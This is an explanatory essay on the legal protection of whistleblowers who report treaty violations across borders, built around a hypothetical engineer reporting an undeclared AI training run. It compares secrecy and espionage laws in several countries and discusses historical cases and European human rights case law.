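# Legal protection for whistleblowers who report treaty violations across borders

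## Why a report across a border creates a legal conflict

A whistleblower is a person who learns of wrongdoing through work and reports it to someone able to act on it. Many countries protect whistleblowers against dismissal and other harm, but often only if they report to a recipient named in the law, such as the employer or a national regulator. A cross-border report goes instead to a foreign government, a foreign regulator or an international body. When a treaty is breached, such a report may be the only kind that could succeed, because the home government may be responsible for the breach. But it can also expose the whistleblower to prosecution. Most of the law and nearly all the cases on the subject come from arms control, corruption, tax, competition, sport and human rights. Proposals for agreements on advanced AI have renewed interest in the subject, because several of them rely on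 insiders to reveal violations.

In a hypothetical case, State A has ratified a treaty on advanced AI that requires each party to declare every training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above a set size. An inspection body based in State B checks the declarations. An engineer who is a citizen of State A works at a laboratory in State A that the government funds and partly directs. While clearing out old storage, the engineer finds scheduling logs and power records for a run that lasted several months, but finds no such run in State A's declaration. The engineer copies the records and sends them to the inspection body.

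The inspection body can now question State A and perhaps demand a visit, but a prosecutor in State A may charge the engineer with disclosing state secrets, meaning information that a state punishes people for revealing because it says this would harm national security. The laboratory can dismiss the engineer and sue over the confidentiality clause in the employment contract. Showing that the records were genuine, or that the run broke the treaty, is not an obvious defence in any of these proceedings.

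The case has to be invented because, as of early December 2026, no AI treaty with inspections is in force. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, relies on reports from its parties and has no inspection body. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's account of that agreement, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned no inspections. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Talks in Geneva on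 a treaty for AI weapons ended on November 21 without agreement, after the United States, Russia and other countries expressed reservations, according to News On Japan's *International Treaty to Regulate AI Weapons Fails to Reach Agreement*. Three days later, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, still treated practical arrangements between the United States and China as a matter for further research and testing.

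If a treaty does come, its form will affect who can receive the engineer's report. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined a database of 33 arms control treaties and found that in bilateral ones the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution about ten times as often as bilateral ones do. Under a treaty between two rivals, the engineer would probably have to report to an official of the other government instead of a neutral body, which would make the report look much more like espionage.

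### What a treaty does in a national court

A treaty is an agreement between states, so State A's promise to declare training runs is owed to the other parties, and they are the ones who can complain if State A breaks it. The judge who tries the engineer applies State A's criminal, contract and employment law. State A's constitution determines whether the judge can also apply the treaty.

In some countries a treaty can take effect directly. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone become binding once published, and courts must set aside a statute that conflicts with them. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, a treaty the government concludes does not change domestic law until Parliament passes a statute. British judges will read an ambiguous statute to fit the country's treaty obligations, but this does little to help a whistleblower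 when a secrecy law is clear. The United States Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but courts directly enforce only those they regard as "self-executing" and leave the rest to Congress.

Even in a Dutch court, the engineer would need a treaty clause precise enough for a judge to apply to an individual. A provision that no party may punish a person for reporting to the inspection body might qualify, but an obligation on states to declare their training runs does not.

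If the treaty did contain that provision, State A could not defend a conviction by citing its own secrecy statute. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules for treaties, bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. International law also treats the acts of a state's courts as acts of the state, so the conviction would itself be a breach. But Article 27 governs State A's dealings with other states. It does not repeal the secrecy statute or give a criminal court any new power to acquit.

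A death penalty case shows how international and domestic law can conflict. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated a treaty on consular relations by failing to tell dozens of arrested Mexicans that they could ask for their consulate's help, and it required American courts to review their convictions and sentences. One of the prisoners, José Ernesto Medellín, took the ruling to the US Supreme Court. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the court accepted that the ruling bound the United States internationally but held that it was not enforceable domestic law because Congress had passed no statute making it so. Texas executed Medellín that August. In a country with the same rule, the engineer could go to prison under a valid domestic judgment even though State A would owe the other treaty parties an explanation for it.

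### Declaring, reporting and not punishing

A treaty with strict reporting rules does not necessarily protect people who report violations, because the reporting it requires is usually done by states. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to declare its stockpiles and production facilities. Such a duty helps a whistleblower only indirectly, by producing a document that an insider can compare with what he or she knows. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement built on declarations makes violations easier to find, because people only have to discover a discrepancy. The engineer only needed to know that the hidden run was missing from the list, not what it was for.

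A rule that allows or requires individuals to report is a separate matter. A right to report leaves the engineer free to keep quiet, but a duty makes silence an offence. The duty can leave the engineer worse off than before if State A enacts it without amending its secrecy law, because the engineer then breaks one statute by reporting and another by staying silent.

Neither rule prevents retaliation, meaning any harm done to a person for reporting, from dismissal to prosecution. Preventing it requires a ban that binds both the laboratory and the prosecutor. Some AI proposals include one. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, would make it a violation to mistreat people who report prohibited training. The treaty in the invented case has no such ban and contains only the duty to declare.

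Inspectors' powers to question staff are no substitute for a ban either. The verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview facility personnel, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites this as a precedent for AI. But representatives of the inspected state are present at these interviews, and few people would denounce their employer in front of them.

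### Citizen reporting in arms control

The idea that ordinary people could help police a disarmament treaty dates from the early nuclear age. After the Second World War, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, argued that governments should encourage their own scientists and engineers to report secret violations to an international authority. In 1958 Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, edited *Inspection for Disarmament*, a study of how inspectors might uncover hidden weapons production. One method it considered was "inspection by the people", and the sociologist William Evan contributed an opinion poll from several countries on whether the public would support it.

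The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn addressed the legal side in *World Peace Through World Law*, first published the same year. They drafted a revised United Nations charter with a disarmament annex that would require people who knew of a violation to report it to a UN inspection service and would forbid nations to penalize them for doing so. Clark and Sohn saw that the duty to report and the ban on punishment had to go together.

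Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who led the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs, developed the idea under the name "societal verification" in a 1993 Pugwash study of a world without nuclear weapons. He wanted the treaty to require every party to pass a national law giving citizens the right and the duty to report suspected violations to the international authority. That would close much of the gap in the engineer's case, because the judge in State A would have a domestic statute to apply. The German judge Dieter Deiseroth also argued for legal protection for whistleblowers in an essay for the 2000 yearbook of VERTIC, a London organization that studies treaty verification.

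None of the major arms control treaties adopted the scheme, so the evidence has to come from people who acted without it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, until defectors exposed it. In 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, revealed secret nuclear work in Iran. International inspectors followed up and found violations, and UN sanctions came later. Both cases strongly suggest that inside information is valuable, since it exposed what treaty monitoring had missed. But the defectors had already left their lives at home behind, and the opposition group wanted to remove the government, so the cases give little reason to expect such information from people still in their jobs.

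### What AI verification studies expect of whistleblowers

The argument for relying on insiders is in one respect stronger for AI than it was for weapons. Missile factories and enrichment plants are hard to hide. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, AI research appears harder to detect because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are data centers and chips, and it needs relatively few chips.

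Developing advanced AI has so far required many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) counts the contributors that developers listed for three well-known models or model families: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These figures probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as data center builders, maintenance crews and suppliers' staff. A state secretly violating a treaty would have to keep all such people quiet.

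Whistleblower programs also need no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say these programs are likely to be a key part of verifying a treaty. They estimate that states could have them ready in less than a year, while many of the technical methods in their survey would take several. They add that insiders can give evidence about loosely worded safety commitments, whereas technical checks often settle only narrow claims. The estimate needs some care because the program they describe includes asylum guarantees and reporting channels that hold up under intense state surveillance. Asylum guarantees depend on law and politics in the countries that would have to grant them, so they could be slow to arrange even without technical obstacles.

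*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists whistleblowers among ten verification methods and classes them, like satellite images, as a method a state can use without the suspected state's consent. It recommends rewards, anonymous channels, job protection and international cooperation to protect people across borders. Its precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays 10 to 30% of the resulting sanctions; three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds shared $83 million. The program is a rather poor model for the engineer, who is reporting a government to outsiders. In the American program, a government rewards people for reporting companies under its own jurisdiction and can protect them with its own laws.

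Baker and colleagues doubt that a program can do much without the suspected state's cooperation, since that state may watch its employees or block their messages. In their design, the state agrees in advance to send relevant staff, at intervals, to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. All of these employees go and stay for the same length of time, so a visit doesn't reveal who reported something. Inside, they look at the declarations that concern their own work and can tell the inspectors if something is wrong. The two sides also agree on what a whistleblower may disclose. Descriptions of a possible violation and leads to follow up are protected, but digital transfers of models, data or code are protected only if they pass through technology that keeps them confidential. Under these rules, the engineer could have safely described the missing run aloud, but may have gone too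 far by copying the logs, which could well count as the laboratory's data.

Harack and colleagues are sceptical of whistleblower programs because a state can keep a violation away from anyone enrolled, staff the secret project with loyal people, and privately threaten the families of those who waver. The state also has no convincing way to prove that it has done none of this. Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower systems can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, and assume that these systems will not work for militaries or secret government projects. Baker and colleagues concede much of this. They call the effectiveness of such programs unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are, and they expect automation to reduce the number of people involved. The remaining dispute is over how small and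 how loyal a team could carry out a large violation. Nobody has tested that for AI, and each advance in automation strengthens the sceptics' case.

Harack and colleagues list laws against sharing sensitive information among the controls that a state might place on its staff to show that it is keeping an agreement. State A could cite its secrecy statute to the other parties as proof of good faith and also use it to prosecute the engineer.

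## Official secrets and espionage laws

Whether State A can convict the engineer depends on whether its secrecy laws make it a crime to tell a treaty body that one's own state is breaking the treaty. Most legislatures seem never to have considered this question. Germany's legislature considered it decades after a court in Leipzig sent an editor to prison for exposing a treaty violation in print.

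### The Weltbühne trial

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to keep an air force. On March 12, 1929, the weekly magazine *Die Weltbühne* revealed that the country was building one anyway, in an article by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer writing under a pseudonym. Kreiser described a coastal flying department of the airline Lufthansa as a disguised branch of the navy, and a department at an airfield in Berlin as its land counterpart. Each had about 30 to 40 aircraft, and some were at times outside Germany.

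Prosecutors charged Kreiser and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, with betraying military secrets under section 1(2) of the Espionage Act of 1914. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest criminal court, tried them in closed session and refused to hear any of the 19 defence witnesses. A military expert testified that the article was accurate, which helped the prosecution because it meant the secret was real. On November 23, 1931, the court sentenced both men to 18 months in prison.

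According to BGH (1992), a later decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the earlier court reasoned that foreign armies could adjust their plans to the information, and that accusing Germany of violating the treaty could itself have unwelcome consequences abroad. The earlier court recognized no right to denounce breaches of international law in public. It held that citizens owed loyalty to their own country and could press for compliance only through its authorities.

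Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served 227 days before an amnesty freed him, but the Nazis arrested him again in 1933. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938 from the effects of his detention.

His daughter later asked the courts to reopen the case and acquit him. She argued that the French army had already known the facts, and that the judges had ignored both the treaty and 1926 German regulations that banned building military aircraft. The Federal Court of Justice rejected her request on December 3, 1992. Under German procedure, a mistake of law, however serious, is not a reason to reopen a final judgment. New facts can be, but the court required proof that foreign governments had known the particular details behind the conviction, not just that Germany was rearming. The only French intelligence report her experts could cite was dated six days after the article. The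 court therefore never decided whether the 1931 judgment was legally correct, and the conviction stood.

### The German answer, step by step

West Germany rewrote its treason law in 1968. Section 93(1) of the *Criminal Code* (1998) defines a state secret as something that only a limited number of people can access and that must stay hidden from a foreign power to prevent a risk of serious harm to the country's external security. A stamp on a document does not decide whether it meets this definition. In the parliamentary committee's report on the reform, *Schriftlicher Bericht des Sonderausschusses für die Strafrechtsreform*, Arndt, Diemer-Nicolaus and colleagues rejected a purely formal test because it would prevent judges from checking whether the secrecy was needed.

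Section 93(2) contains the exception that Ossietzky lacked. It excludes only two kinds of illegality from the definition of state secrets: arms control violations that Germany is hiding from its treaty partners, and violations of the "free democratic basic order", the core of the constitution.

If State A had copied these provisions, the engineer's lawyer would first argue that the hidden training run violates an arms control agreement. That argument is doubtful. Arndt and colleagues did not want to limit the exception to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so new technology is not automatically excluded. But the German text refers to *Rüstungsbeschränkungen*, limits on armaments, and the treaty in the invented case only obliges State A to declare its runs. A judge could well decide that an undeclared run breaks a reporting rule but not a limit on arms. The argument would be much stronger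 if the treaty capped the size of military training runs.

Arndt and colleagues explain that the exception does not apply once treaty partners know of the deviation, so the engineer also depends on the other parties not having known. They had in mind old limits that everyone had stopped observing but nobody had formally repealed. But if State B's satellites had already detected the run, a prosecutor could argue that the logs had never lost their protection, even though the engineer could not have known about the detection. Ossietzky might have met the same problem under the modern law, because one of his daughter's own experts concluded that the Allies already knew of serious violations in March 1929.

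If the exception does apply, the engineer can give the logs to a newspaper without committing treason or any of the related disclosure offences. Sending them to State B could still be an offence under Section 97a, which punishes anyone who passes such an illegal secret to a foreign power or its intermediary and thereby creates a risk of serious harm to external security. The penalty is the same as for treason, at least a year in prison and up to life in especially serious cases. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the engineer wanted to hurt State A. Obtaining an illegal secret in order to pass it on is also an offence, which might cover copying the logs, though not discovering them by accident.

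Heinrich (2017), in *Die Staatsschutzdelikte im Lichte des Medienstrafrechts*, a commentary on these offences, explains why the law treats disclosure to a newspaper differently from disclosure to a foreign government. Publication opens the illegality to public debate, which may lead to its correction, so the law accepts some danger to security. A private message to another state brings no such debate and leaves the home government believing that the secret is safe. Heinrich adds that the danger can come from the illegality itself, so State B's anger at being deceived could count against the engineer. A whistleblower who thinks that telling the foreign power is allowed has usually made an avoidable mistake of law, which may reduce the sentence but does not prevent conviction.

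This reasoning fits a spy better than the engineer, because an inspection body exists to get violations corrected and can pursue them without involving the press. The 1968 legislators had the press and hostile agents in mind, and section 97a does not provide for a confidential report meant to restore compliance.

Section 97b covers people who get the law or the facts wrong. If the engineer believed that the run was an illegal secret but it was an ordinary state secret, the usual penalties apply if the engineer was to blame for the mistake, did not intend to prevent the supposed violation, or chose an inappropriate way of preventing it. A disclosure is typically inappropriate if the person did not first seek help from a member of the federal parliament. Officials, soldiers and people formally bound to secrecy must also go to a superior first. This requirement could apply to the engineer, given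 the government's role in the laboratory.

Disclosing state secrets to members of parliament may also be a crime. Arndt and colleagues hold that it is not, because members of parliament are not unauthorized recipients. Heinrich reports that most legal commentators now disagree and regard only the responsible parliamentary committees as generally entitled to state secrets. On this reading, the code pushes worried employees towards people they may not be allowed to tell.

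Read literally, section 97b also treats some mistaken reporters better than correct ones. An engineer who wrongly told State B that there had been a breach could in theory escape punishment by meeting all the section's conditions, but section 97a gives an engineer who was right no similar way to avoid punishment. Heinrich mentions a minority view that would apply section 97a to the mistaken reporter too, and criticizes section 97b as a whole for withdrawing much of what section 93(2) grants.

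### Whether a treaty body is a foreign power

The engineer in the invented case wrote to an inspection body, so the case depends largely on whether such a body is a "foreign power". The *Criminal Code* does not define the term in these sections, but its wording elsewhere helps the engineer. Section 87, on sabotage, and section 100, on contacts meant to start a war, refer to a "government, organisation or institution" outside Germany, while sections 94 and 97a refer only to a foreign power. This difference suggests that legislators would have used the broader wording in sections 94 and 97a if they had wanted to include international organizations. Courts are also not supposed to stretch the text of a criminal statute to resolve doubts about it.

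On this reading, the engineer has only told an unauthorized person, so section 97a does not apply. If the hidden run also falls under the arms control exception, the report is not a crime under the treason provisions. If the run falls outside the exception, the logs remain a state secret, and the engineer faces six months to five years in prison under section 95 for revealing a secret that the government was keeping hidden. The heavier treason charge would require proof that the engineer meant to harm State A or benefit a foreign power.

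A prosecutor has a good reply, however, because telling an intermediary is the same offence as telling the foreign power. Heinrich describes intermediaries as people whose work for or on behalf of a foreign power means they can be expected to pass the secret on to its leadership. Inspectors employed by the treaty body do not obviously fit this description, but an expert on loan from State B's defence ministry might, as might the staff of a body that must forward every allegation to its member governments. Whether an email is treasonable could therefore depend on who works in the office that receives it.

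The danger to security also depends on the recipient. Arndt and colleagues point out that disclosing a secret to some powers may do no harm while disclosing it to others does. The risk would be harder to prove if the email went to an inspection body with strict confidentiality rules than if it went to one whose reports go straight to State A's rivals. Leaving the country before sending the email would not help the sender, because section 5 of the code applies the treason provisions to acts committed abroad, regardless of local law.

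### The same report under other laws

The main American, British and Chinese secrecy offences have no equivalent of section 93(2). Under most of the laws below, it is not a defence that the secret is a treaty violation. The laws differ in who counts as a forbidden recipient and how much harm the prosecution has to prove.

| Law | Recipients covered | Main elements | Maximum penalty | Defence open to the engineer |
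|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 97a | Foreign power or its intermediary | Illegal secret; risk of serious harm to external security | Life | None for good motives; section 97b for some mistakes |
| US, 18 USC 793(d) and (e) | Anyone not entitled to the information | Wilful disclosure of national defense information | 10 years | None for public interest |
| US, 18 USC 794(a) | Foreign governments, their agents and citizens | Intent or reason to believe that the information will injure the US or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in limited cases | None for public interest |
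| US, 18 USC 798 | Any unauthorized person | Classified information on codes or communications intelligence | 10 years | None for public interest |
| UK, Official Secrets Act 1989 | Anyone, without lawful authority | Damage, except where the defendant is intelligence staff | 2 years | Ignorance of the subject matter or of the damage |
| UK, National Security Act 2023, section 1 | Anyone, if there is a link to a foreign power | Protected information; purpose prejudicial to the UK | Life | None for public interest |
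| China, Criminal Law, Article 111 | Any institution, organization or person outside China | Unlawful supply of state secrets or intelligence | Life, or death under Article 113 | None for public interest |
| Russia, Criminal Code, Article 275 | Foreign state, foreign or international organization | State secret, or other help against Russia's security | Life | None for public interest |
| Russia, Criminal Code, Article 275.1 | The same | Confidential cooperation against Russia's security | 8 years | None for public interest |
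| Hong Kong, 2024 ordinance, disclosure | Anyone, without lawful authority | Disclosure of a state secret | 10 years | Narrow public interest defence |
| Hong Kong, 2024 ordinance, espionage | Anyone, if the information is useful to an "external force" | Intent to endanger national security | 20 years | None for public interest |

The American provisions are usually called the Espionage Act. Section 794 would cover most reports to an inspection body, whatever the body's legal status, because it extends to any "subject, or citizen" of a foreign country, and international inspectorates employ many foreign citizens. The engineer would not need to wish the United States any harm, because the Supreme Court held in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) that an advantage to any foreign nation, friend or enemy, is enough. Evidence that a rival has broken a treaty is an advantage to the other parties.

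The prosecution would still have to show that the logs relate to the national defense. This would be easy to show for a military model and harder for a commercial one that receives public money. An executive order forbids American officials to classify information to conceal violations of law. The engineer could cite the order as evidence that the secrecy was improper, but it creates no defense to an Espionage Act charge. Section 798 would apply only if the run involved codes or intercepted communications, as it might if the model were trained to break encryption.

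Britain divides the subject between two statutes. One of them, the Official Secrets Act 1989, covers leaks to anyone. It mainly binds officials and government contractors, and the engineer's laboratory could well be a contractor. For most of them the prosecution must prove damage, such as harm to the armed forces or to British interests abroad, but not for members of the intelligence services. David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, was prosecuted under the Act after giving documents to a newspaper. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that the offences charged allow no public interest defence. The judges found this compatible with freedom of expression because Shayler could have raised his concerns with designated officials, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. A jury later convicted him, and he received six months in prison.

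The National Security Act 2023 replaced Britain's older espionage laws and carries far heavier penalties. Its main disclosure offence requires a link to a foreign power. Unlike the German code, the Act defines that term, which covers foreign governments, their agencies and ruling parties but not international organizations. A report that stays within the inspection body therefore looks safer than one to State B's embassy. But the link also exists when a person intends to benefit a foreign power. Prosecutors could argue that anyone who reports a treaty violation intends to benefit the deceived states, and the engineer would answer that the aim was compliance. The courts have not yet settled the point.

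China's Article 111 covers every recipient outside the country. The ordinary sentence is five to ten years. The offence also covers "intelligence", which the Supreme People's Court has interpreted as including unpublished matters that affect national security and interests. Courts rely on the secrecy administration to assess whether a document was secret, which makes German-style judicial review unlikely. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", information that falls short of a state secret but whose release would have adverse effects. Scheduling logs from a government-backed laboratory could easily qualify as work secrets.

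Russia's treason article expressly covers disclosures to an international organization, so the argument over the words "foreign power" cannot arise. Under Article 275.1, added in 2022, a Russian citizen commits an offence by establishing confidential cooperation with a foreign state or an international organization in order to help it act against Russia's security, even if no secret is disclosed. A Russian court would decide whether a treaty inspection is an act against Russia's security. Russia's 1993 law on state secrets forbids officials to classify facts about violations of law by state bodies, which resembles section 93(2) on paper. It would help the engineer only if a court accepted that a breach of the treaty was such a violation.

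Hong Kong's Safeguarding National Security Ordinance has the only real public interest defence in the table. A person may disclose a state secret to reveal a serious threat to public order, safety or health, or a serious failure in the government's lawful functioning. The disclosure must go no further than necessary, and the public interest in it must "manifestly" outweigh the interest in secrecy. Disclosing a dangerous training run might meet these conditions. The defence does not cover the espionage offence, which refers to "external forces", a term that includes international organizations under the ordinance.

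### Vanunu, Mirzayanov and Gun

Three well-known cases give some idea of how such laws work in practice. All three people went to the press, so their cases show more about how the laws treat the information disclosed than about how they treat disclosure to a treaty body.

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, secretly photographed its interior. The *Sunday Times* published his account in October 1986, which led experts to conclude that Israel had a substantial nuclear arsenal. By then, Israeli agents had lured Vanunu from London to Rome, drugged him and taken him to Israel. A court convicted him in closed proceedings of treason and aggravated espionage, and he served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. An exception like section 93(2) would not have protected him, because Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its arsenal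 therefore did not violate it. A defence tied to treaty violations does not protect whistleblowers in a state that has not joined the treaty, however dangerous the secret they reveal.

Vil Mirzayanov's disclosure also came too early for such a defence. In September 1992 Mirzayanov, a chemist at Moscow's main chemical weapons institute, co-wrote a newspaper article revealing that Russia had developed a new class of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. Russia was then about to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, which did not take effect until 1997. The authorities arrested him that October for disclosing state secrets. His trial opened behind closed doors in January 1994 but collapsed within weeks, because the secrecy rules he had allegedly broken were unpublished and Russia's new constitution barred the use of unpublished rules that affect people's rights. Prosecutors dropped the case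 in March 1994, after protests from scientists abroad. The outcome owed more to a short period of legal reform than to any right to report. Prosecutors today could also use Articles 275 and 275.1.

Katharine Gun's case comes closest to disclosing a treaty violation in progress. Gun was a translator at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In early 2003 she leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegations before a vote on the invasion of Iraq. Such surveillance arguably breaches the 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the UN. Prosecutors charged her under section 1 of the Official Secrets Act, which did not require them to prove damage and, after *Shayler*, allowed no public interest defence. Her lawyers instead planned to argue necessity, claiming that she had acted to save lives by preventing an unlawful war, and asked for the government's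 legal advice on the invasion. In February 2004 the prosecution offered no evidence, and she went free.

Gun's acquittal left the law as it was, because no court ruled on her argument. But it showed that a defence with an uncertain legal basis can still put pressure on a government, since contesting it may mean disclosing documents that the government wants to protect. The engineer could not count on the same result, because necessity usually requires an imminent threat to life, and few people could prove that a training run that had already finished posed one.

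### The argument over a public interest defence

With a public interest defence, the engineer would avoid conviction if the benefit of the disclosure outweighed the harm. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended such a defence in 2020. The defendant would have to prove that it was in the public interest for the particular recipient to know the information and for it to be disclosed in that manner. A confidential report to an inspection body would meet this test much more easily than a mass leak. The commission also proposed an independent commissioner to investigate concerns that officials cannot safely raise inside government. Parliament did not include the defence in the National Security Act 2023.

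Governments object that a person who leaks knows only some of the facts. An engineer with one set of logs cannot know whether the run was a joint project with an ally, or whether exposing it would reveal how State A protects its computers. A jury would consider the question only after the damage had happened. Prosecutors might also have to reveal more secrets to rebut the defence, which could make it impossible to try a guilty person. The British government made several of these points when it consulted on new espionage laws in 2021, and warned that the proposed defence could encourage harmful disclosures.

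Arndt and colleagues had raised a different difficulty in 1968, when a group of law professors proposed punishing disclosure only if it did more harm than good to the general welfare. Judges would have had to compare unlike things, such as military security and wasted public money, and predict the political consequences of a leak while these were still unfolding. The committee thought no court could do this. It accepted a narrower kind of balancing, in which a gain in external security offsets a loss in external security. On that basis, the engineer could argue that State A may be safer if exposing the hidden run prevents an arms race.

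The case for a public interest defence is strongest where the government is the wrongdoer. Internal channels and requests for permission, on which the judges in *Shayler* relied, then lead back to the people responsible for the violation. Whistleblowers may not know the wider picture, but that is a reason to put the burden of proof on the defendant, as the Law Commission suggested. Courts already hear secret evidence in closed session. The Tshwane Principles, guidelines on national security and access to information that experts and civil society groups completed in 2013, also support such a defence. Some defendants would abuse it, as governments argue, but that risk has to be weighed against laws under which even a correct and careful report can bring a life sentence.

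Section 93(2) suggests a way to avoid the hardest part of the dispute, weighing benefits against harms. A court need only decide whether the hidden facts violate an arms control agreement and whether the treaty partners knew, and judges routinely decide questions like these. For the engineer, the more useful reform would probably be to extend the section 93(2) exception to AI treaties and to exempt reports to the inspection body from section 97a.

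Even a general public interest defence might not protect disclosures to foreign or international bodies. Canada has had such a defence since 2001 for people permanently bound to secrecy, who must normally raise the matter with a senior official and then an independent review body before disclosing it elsewhere. The defence covers unauthorized disclosure but not the separate offences of passing protected information to a "foreign entity", a term that includes a group or association of foreign powers. A treaty body made up of governments could meet that definition.

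## Telling a whistleblower from a spy or a planted source

Legislators hesitate to protect reports to foreign bodies partly because spies also send secrets abroad, and a captured spy can claim to be a whistleblower. A law that protects the engineer needs some way to tell whistleblowers from spies. The inspection body worries instead that the logs are fake and that somebody sent them to get State A into trouble.

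### Five features that distinguish sources

A leaker gives confidential information to outsiders, usually journalists, whether or not it shows wrongdoing. A paid informant sells information to an authority. A defector leaves one state for a rival and usually brings information. A spy gathers secrets for a foreign power, normally on its instructions. A planted source passes on false or selected information for someone who wants to mislead the recipient.

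Whistleblowers differ from spies and planted sources in what they disclose, how much, to whom, why and for what reward. A typical whistleblower reveals wrongdoing and little else to someone who can stop it, and gets nothing in return, but many real cases fit this description only partly.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a laboratory in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, defected to Britain in 1989. He disclosed a grave treaty violation, as a whistleblower would, but he disclosed it to British intelligence, a rival state's service. Ryszard Kukliński, a colonel on the Polish general staff, gave the CIA thousands of pages of Warsaw Pact military plans before fleeing in 1981. By most accounts he took no money and wanted to save Poland from a war planned in Moscow. His unselfish purpose does not make him a whistleblower, though, because he worked with the CIA for years and most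 of what he supplied was ordinary military planning.

A source who is paid can still be a genuine whistleblower. By 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission had paid about $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, according to the HKS Student Policy Review's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law*.

The number of documents someone takes can also mislead, as the "LuxLeaks" affair showed. Antoine Deltour, an auditor leaving the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents in 2010, many of them about tax deals for multinational companies. Raphaël Halet, another PwC employee, later gave 16 documents to the journalist Deltour had supplied, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Luxembourg's courts eventually cleared Deltour over the tax deals but fined Halet €1,000, largely because they thought his documents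 added nothing essential. A large disclosure is harder to defend when most of it shows no wrongdoing. Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, gave WikiLeaks a video of an American helicopter crew killing Iraqi civilians, but also hundreds of thousands of other documents, and was sentenced to 35 years in prison.

### The European test

Europe's main test for whistleblowers comes from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office had dismissed Iacob Guja, the head of its press department, after he gave a newspaper letters that suggested political interference in a case against police officers. The court held unanimously that the dismissal violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. It set out six criteria: the channel used, the authenticity of the information, the person's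 good faith, the public interest, the harm done and the severity of the punishment. In 2023 the court refined these criteria in *Halet v. Luxembourg* and ruled for Halet by 12 votes to 5.

Suppose State A is a party to the convention and prosecutes the engineer after the laboratory dismisses him or her. The court would weigh the six criteria together, without ranking them.

The European Court of Human Rights normally expects employees to approach a superior or another competent authority first and to go public only as a last resort. It makes exceptions when the internal channel does not work, retaliation is likely, or the information concerns the employer's core business. The last exception applied to Halet because arranging favourable tax treatment was part of PwC's core business. The engineer could make a similar argument about a laboratory that trains models for the government responsible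 for the false declaration. An inspection body is also more discreet than a newspaper, but the leading cases do not settle whether a foreign or international body counts as a competent authority.

On authenticity, the engineer does not have to be right but must check the information as far as circumstances allow. Lothar Gawlik, a doctor in Liechtenstein, lost on this point in 2021. He had told prosecutors that a colleague was practising euthanasia, and the court accepted that he believed it. But he had looked only at electronic patient files he knew were incomplete, and the paper files would have shown his suspicion was unfounded. The engineer should therefore at least check whether State A declared the run under another name or in a later amendment.

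Good faith is easier to show, because the engineer has no grudge and nothing to gain. The public interest is also strong. The European Court of Human Rights gives most weight to information about unlawful acts, less to conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, and least to matters that merely cause controversy. A hidden training run might fall into the middle group if State A never made the treaty duty part of its domestic law. But in *Halet* the court also recognized that information can be of public interest to other states and their citizens, which helps the engineer because most of the people State A deceived live elsewhere.

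The European Court of Human Rights weighs the public interest against all the harm that the disclosure is likely to cause, including harm to third parties and to national security. The engineer limited this harm by sending scheduling and power records instead of the model itself. The court found a €1,000 fine excessive for Halet, so it would want strong reasons for a prison term. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), it also ruled for a military intelligence employee whom Romania had convicted for publicizing secret information about irregular wiretaps. However, *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, a guide by the court's registry, notes that breaching some duties of secrecy can legitimately be a crime.

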